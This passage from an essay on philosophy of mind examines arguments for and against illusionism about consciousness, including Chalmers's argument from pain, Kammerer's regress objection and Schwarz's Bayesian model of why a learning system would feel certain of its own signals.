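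This is a serious objection to the idea that acquaintance explains what we say about experience, but a weaker one to Balog's claim that acquaintance could be physical. Frankish says it is hard to see how physical properties could reveal themselves to us directly, but Balog never claimed that they reveal their physical nature. She also thinks people may never be able to explain fully, in physical terms, why they feel so directly acquainted with their experiences. Illusionists can't be content with that, because they have promised to explain the feeling.

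### The argument from pain

Chalmers thinks the best argument against strong illusionism is a short one:

1. People sometimes feel pain.
2. Strong illusionism implies that nobody ever feels pain.
3. So strong illusionism is false.

Chalmers models his argument on G. E. Moore's reply to philosophers who doubted the external world. In 1939 Moore held up his hands, said "here is one hand, and here is another", and concluded that external things exist. Moore thought we are more certain of our hands than of any argument against them. Chalmers similarly thinks the fact that people feel pain is more obvious than any premise of an illusionist's argument. His argument is a form of the certainty argument, but it doesn't assume that anyone is infallible.

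An illusionist might answer that people do feel pain, in the sense that they are in a state with the right causes and effects. Chalmers says this avoids the issue, because introspection makes it seem obvious that people feel pain in the phenomenal sense. He advises illusionists to deny that anyone feels pain, as Dennett did in a 1978 paper. They can then say that our brains detect damage, evaluate it negatively and misdescribe what they are doing.

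Chalmers imagines how the conversation would go on. The illusionist complains that the realist has assumed what he needs to prove. The realist says that he hasn't relied on any theory, because it was obvious that people feel pain before philosophers began to argue about it. The illusionist agrees that it is obvious, but says that obvious things are sometimes false and that his theory predicts people will find this one obvious. The realist accepts the prediction, but says his evidence is that people feel pain, not that he finds it obvious. The illusionist doesn't accept this as evidence.

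The two sides are stuck because they agree about everything that anyone will say, do or find convincing, but disagree about whether the evidence includes the pain or only the judgement that there is pain. Illusionism is false if the evidence includes the pain, but otherwise it explains the evidence at least as well as realism does. No further prediction or experiment would settle whether to count private evidence, the question that also divided Chalmers from critics who appealed to simplicity. Chalmers still thinks the realist is right, though he admits that the illusionist has the more interesting side of the conversation and the realist mostly stamps his foot.

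Other realists think the illusionist has misunderstood what pain is. Shabasson (2024), in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, quotes Philip Goff's remark that all there is to a feeling is how it feels, and that "when you feel it, you know how it feels". If so, nobody can have the pain and lack evidence for it. But this claim is about people who have feelings, and the illusionist doubts that anyone does. In a 2017 lecture that Chalmers quotes, Galen Strawson said that a number of twentieth-century thinkers had denied "something we know with certainty to exist", and called this the most remarkable episode in the history of human thought. The denial may be extraordinary, but that isn't an argument against it. The only other reason Strawson gives is our certainty that experience exists, and the illusionist already rejects that certainty.

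The argument from pain may still be a good one, because an argument can give a person knowledge even if it will not persuade someone who rejects its first premise. The realist does need to be entitled to that premise, and the question is what entitles him to it.

### Kammerer's objection

Kammerer (2022), in *How can you be so sure?*, argues that realists are not entitled to such certainty about experience unless they first assume that illusionism is false. Kammerer, himself an illusionist, grants that it seems obvious that we feel pain, and that when people say they are in pain, something awful is happening that makes them cry and scream. He denies only that what is happening has the felt quality that introspection attributes to it.

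Loginov (2024), in *Illusionism, Moore, and Chalmers*, sets out the argument in some detail. It goes roughly like this:

1. Ordinary obviousness is enough to defeat a sceptic who has no positive evidence for his view. It is not enough to defeat science. It seemed obvious that two distant events either happen at the same time or do not, and Einstein's theory of relativity overturned this.
2. Illusionists have positive arguments that draw on science. So the realist needs to say that pain is obvious in a stronger way, one that no scientific argument could outweigh. Kammerer calls this "super-Moorean" certainty.
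3. Illusionists can use the same arguments against the claim that we have this certainty. A special relation to experience that guarantees its own truth fits into the natural world no better than experience does, and we can explain why people believe in it without supposing that it exists.
4. The realist can say that it is also super-obvious that he has super-Moorean certainty. The illusionist then repeats the argument about that claim, and so on.
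5. After enough steps, common sense has nothing to say. Nobody has a strong natural intuition about whether it is obvious that it is obvious, ten times over, that people feel pain.
6. The realist must then fall back on a philosophical theory, such as the theory of acquaintance. But that theory already implies that illusionism is false, so he begs the question.

Schwitzgebel (2022), in *How to Defeat Higher-Order Regress Arguments for Skepticism*, compares Kammerer's argument to one of Hume's. Hume said that since I sometimes make mistakes in arithmetic, I should slightly doubt that 7 + 5 = 12. I should then doubt my estimate of that doubt, then my estimate of the second doubt, and so on until I have no confidence left. Schwitzgebel sees three ways to stop this regress and thinks each also works against Kammerer.

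One response to a regress of doubts is to stop at some level. A person may be justified in believing something if it is obvious, and perhaps obviously obvious, without having to defend every further level. Another response is to allow doubts at every level but make each smaller than the last. If I start out certain and subtract 5 percentage points for the first doubt, 2.5 for the second, 1.25 for the third, and so on, the total never exceeds 10 points, so my confidence never falls below 90 per cent. A higher-level thought might also raise my confidence, if I decide that I had been too cautious.

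Kammerer answered in the comments under Schwitzgebel's post that he thinks he has a particular reason for doubt at every level, and that these reasons all push in the same direction. Hume, by contrast, had no particular reason to doubt his arithmetic at the third level. Kammerer's claim is that the realist will reach a level with no intuition to appeal to, not that doubts add up for ever. Schwitzgebel replied that the realist may not need one, because when something is obvious to a person, perhaps it is normally also obvious that it is obvious, and so on upwards. If that principle is true, the realist has what he needs at every level, even if the principle itself is not obvious.

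Schwitzgebel has the stronger argument in this exchange, because we don't generally lose our right to a belief when we can't justify that right any further. Chalmers made a similar point when he denied that being certain of a feeling requires being certain that one is certain. Kammerer can insist that he has evidence against the realist's certainty and isn't merely asking the realist to justify it. But his evidence at the higher levels is the same debunking argument and argument from oddity. If those arguments outweigh the apparent fact that my hand hurts, the illusionist doesn't need the higher levels, and if they don't, it is unclear how repeating them would help.

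Loginov doubts that they are strong enough. Einstein's theory made specific predictions that observers later confirmed, and scientists built a large body of research on it. Illusionism has nothing comparable. Kammerer might say that we could have preferred Einstein's theory for its simplicity alone. Loginov accepts this in principle, but he thinks it much less clear that simplicity favours illusionism. If he is right, the realist may not need super-Moorean certainty.

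### Whether common sense includes experience

Loginov nevertheless rejects the argument from pain. He is content with the first line, since illusionists can agree that people feel pain and argue afterwards about what this amounts to. He objects to the second. In Moore's proof, the corresponding step is that if there are hands, there are external objects. That step relies on the thought that things like hands can exist when nobody perceives them, which Loginov takes to be plain common sense. If I put a kettle on the stove and leave the kitchen, I assume that it is still there and that the water will boil. Chalmers relies instead on the thought that if there is pain, there is something it is like to feel it, in a sense that no functional description captures. Loginov denies that this is common sense, for three reasons:

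- "What-it-is-likeness" is a technical term, and Chalmers can't easily do without it.
- It is hard to find an everyday example of the thought. Loginov teaches philosophy of mind, and says that even his students take time to learn how to use the term.
- When a doctor asks what a pain feels like, the patient says something like "as if something were pricking me from inside". An illusionist can give a functional account of any answer of this kind. If the realist says "it feels like *this*" instead, he is no longer using language in an ordinary way.

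He also argues that the second line isn't true by definition, because Chalmers says illusionism is coherent. This seems mistaken. Chalmers thinks a coherent illusionist would deny that anyone feels pain. Such an illusionist can still accept that feeling pain means having an experience, just as an atheist can accept that a god would be divine.

Loginov's test also seems too strict. He asks for an everyday example that illusionists can't reinterpret, but idealists can reinterpret an example like the kettle by saying that God perceives it while everyone is out of the kitchen. Loginov calls that addition superfluous, but a realist will say the same about a functional translation of "it hurts".

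His argument does raise a question that psychologists can study. Chalmers says people who talk of feeling pain normally mean the experience, while Loginov suspects they more often mean that something bad is happening to them. In 2010 Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery found that ordinary people were much more willing to say that a robot could see red than that it could feel pain. Philosophers treat both as examples of experience, but Sytsma and Machery concluded that ordinary people have no single concept that covers both. In 2019 Sytsma and Ozdemir reported further evidence that the philosophers' concept is not widespread.

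Chalmers replies that he had predicted the result about robots. Words such as "see" and "pain" can refer either to a function or to an experience, and "see" suggests the function more strongly. Someone who says a robot sees red may mean only that it can sort red things from green ones. He is neutral about whether most people have a general concept of experience. He thinks his argument requires only concepts of particular experiences, such as pain, because pain is the only experience it mentions. He acknowledged in 2018 that psychologists had done surprisingly little work on whether ordinary people share the intuitions behind the hard problem.

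The 2020 PhilPapers survey has better figures for philosophers. About 62 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that there is a hard problem of consciousness, and about 30 per cent rejected it or leaned against it. The gap is close to the one Chalmers had found in his informal surveys in the 1990s. But he and Kammerer disagree about a different question. Many functionalists find it obvious that people feel pain but think that this poses no special problem. An illusionist may feel the force of the hard problem as strongly as anyone and conclude that we are built to feel it. The figures do make it difficult to claim that the hard problem itself is obvious, since nearly a third of these professional philosophers doubt that there is one.

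### Why a machine that learns might feel certain

Everyone in this dispute has to explain why people are so sure of their own experience. Wolfgang Schwarz, who also defended self-knowledge against Williamson's argument about feeling cold, has proposed an explanation that does not require experience in the realist's sense. He first set it out in *Imaginary Foundations* (2018), and more simply in *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts* (2019).

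An animal has to update its picture of the world when something stimulates its senses, but the same stimulus can have different causes. A snake in the grass and an oddly shaped stick may affect the eye in the same way, so an animal that always concluded "snake" would often be wrong. Its conclusion should depend on what it already believes. If it left a stick there earlier, it should conclude that it is probably seeing the stick.

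Engineers who build artificial systems deal with this by adding extra variables to the system's model of the world, which stand for the signals from its sensors. When a signal arrives, it directly sets the matching variable. The system then works out what probably caused it, using Bayes's theorem. Suppose that a certain signal occurs 80 per cent of the time when there is a snake in view, 40 per cent of the time when there is a snake-like stick, and 5 per cent of the time when there is neither. In an unfamiliar patch of grass, the system gives a snake a probability of 10 per cent, a stick 10 per cent and neither 80 per cent. It therefore expects the signal with a probability of

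(0.8 × 0.1) + (0.4 × 0.1) + (0.05 × 0.8) = 0.16

When the signal arrives, the probability of a snake rises to 0.08 / 0.16, or 50 per cent. The table compares this with a patch where the system remembers leaving a stick.

| | Unfamiliar patch, before | Unfamiliar patch, after | Patch with the stick, before | Patch with the stick, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a snake | 10% | 50% | 1% | 2% |
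| There is a stick | 10% | 25% | 90% | 97% |
| There is neither | 80% | 25% | 9% | 1% |
| This signal is occurring | 16% | 100% | 37% | 100% |

The same signal leads to very different conclusions about the grass, as it should, and the system never becomes certain of any of them. It does become certain that the signal is occurring. If it were only 90 per cent confident of that, it would need some further basis for choosing 90 over 80, and it would have to take that basis for granted.

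The system doesn't need information about what the signal is in physical terms. If it lacks information about whether its sensors release a certain chemical, receiving the signal will not provide it. The new variable is connected to everything else in the system's picture of the world only by probabilities, which the system can revise. Schwarz calls statements about such variables "imaginary", by analogy with imaginary numbers, because they serve to help with calculations about the world rather than to describe a further part of it.

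If the system learned to talk and began to think about itself, it would find that it was sure of something it hadn't inferred from anything else and that no physical description seemed to imply. It might conclude that it had access to a special kind of fact, and that other systems had such facts of their own, which it could never check. Schwarz thinks that evolution gave our brains something like this design, though with a lot of processing before any signal reaches our general picture of the world, and that this is why experience seems private, certain and non-physical.

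Schwarz concludes that there are no special properties of this kind, but not that nobody feels pain. He imagines a community of such systems who say a certain sentence whenever they burn their fingers. The sentence is not short for any physical description, but the rules of their language make it correct to say in those circumstances, so Schwarz is inclined to call it true. He thinks "I am feeling pain" works roughly like this in English. If so, the first line of Chalmers's argument is true. Chalmers would say that the sentence is then true only in a sense that leaves out the pain.

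A realist can accept Schwarz's account as a description of what the brain does and add that experience accompanies the signals, so the account does not show that illusionism is true. Chalmers, who has called this approach one of the most promising for the meta-problem, could accept it on those terms. But if the account is even roughly right, people would feel certain whether or not they had experiences in the realist's sense. Their feeling of certainty would then be no evidence that they have such experiences, and a defender of the certainty argument would have to appeal to the experience itself.

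Kammerer (2021), in *Certainty and our sense of acquaintance with experiences*, makes two objections. The first is that we are not completely certain of our experiences. In an example much like Churchland's spy, a blindfolded student who expects a razor screams in pain at the touch of an icicle, then admits that he only felt cold. People also give up the belief that they see the whole scene in front of them in detail, and strong illusionists say that they have no phenomenal experiences at all. None of them could do this if they had been completely certain. We may be very nearly certain, but that would not make experience special, because Kammerer is also very nearly certain that his name is François.

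His other objection is that certainty would not explain why experience seems to be directly present to us. He asks readers to imagine waking up completely certain that there is intelligent life on Mars. They would bet their lives on it, but they would have no idea how they knew, and the Martians would not seem present to them. Some people with Capgras delusion, the belief that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, may be in a similar position. One such patient, who believed that he had two families, told his doctor that he had tried and failed to understand it, and that he would find the story hard to believe if someone else told it. He seemed to be sure of it without feeling that he had any special access to it.

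Schwarz replied in *Kammerer on acquaintance and certainty* (January 2023) that the student was wrong about how to classify his sensation, much as someone can know exactly what gnocchi are and be wrong about whether they count as pasta. Illusionists reject a theory about experience, and the signals in Schwarz's model do not include one. He wants to explain instead how someone sitting at a desk can completely rule out that she is having the experiences of a normal day's skiing. He is less sure that she can rule out feeling very slightly warmer than she does. He admits that no brain could do all the calculations his model requires, and claims only that we work somewhat like it.

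This is a good answer to the first objection, and it agrees with what Chalmers said about the person who mistakes cold for heat. It also makes the claim of certainty more modest, since we may not be able to put what we are certain of into words without risking a mistake.

On the second objection, Schwarz agrees that certainty does not always bring a sense of direct contact, but he thinks the way it arises may do so. A signal makes the system certain, without any reasoning, of something it was uncertain about a moment before, so the system would naturally think that a fact had just revealed itself. Kammerer replied that this account does not need certainty, because a signal that made the system merely very confident would have the same effect. Schwarz answered that certainty still helps the explanation, because people think experience is fully revealed to them and not just present.

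The Martian and the Capgras patient are not close tests of Schwarz's proposal. Each has one fixed belief that does not depend on what he is sensing, whereas the signals Schwarz describes change from moment to moment as a person looks around or touches a stove. A better test would be someone who became certain of new facts about Mars every second, without inference, and whose certainty changed whenever he turned his head. It is much less clear that such a person would feel no contact with Mars. Kammerer prefers to say that introspection itself represents our experiences as states we know about directly, so the belief in acquaintance is part of the content of introspection. Schwarz hopes to derive that belief from how any efficient learner handles its signals. This would explain more if it worked, but he has not yet shown why the learner would believe it is aware of the signal, and not just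 certain of it.
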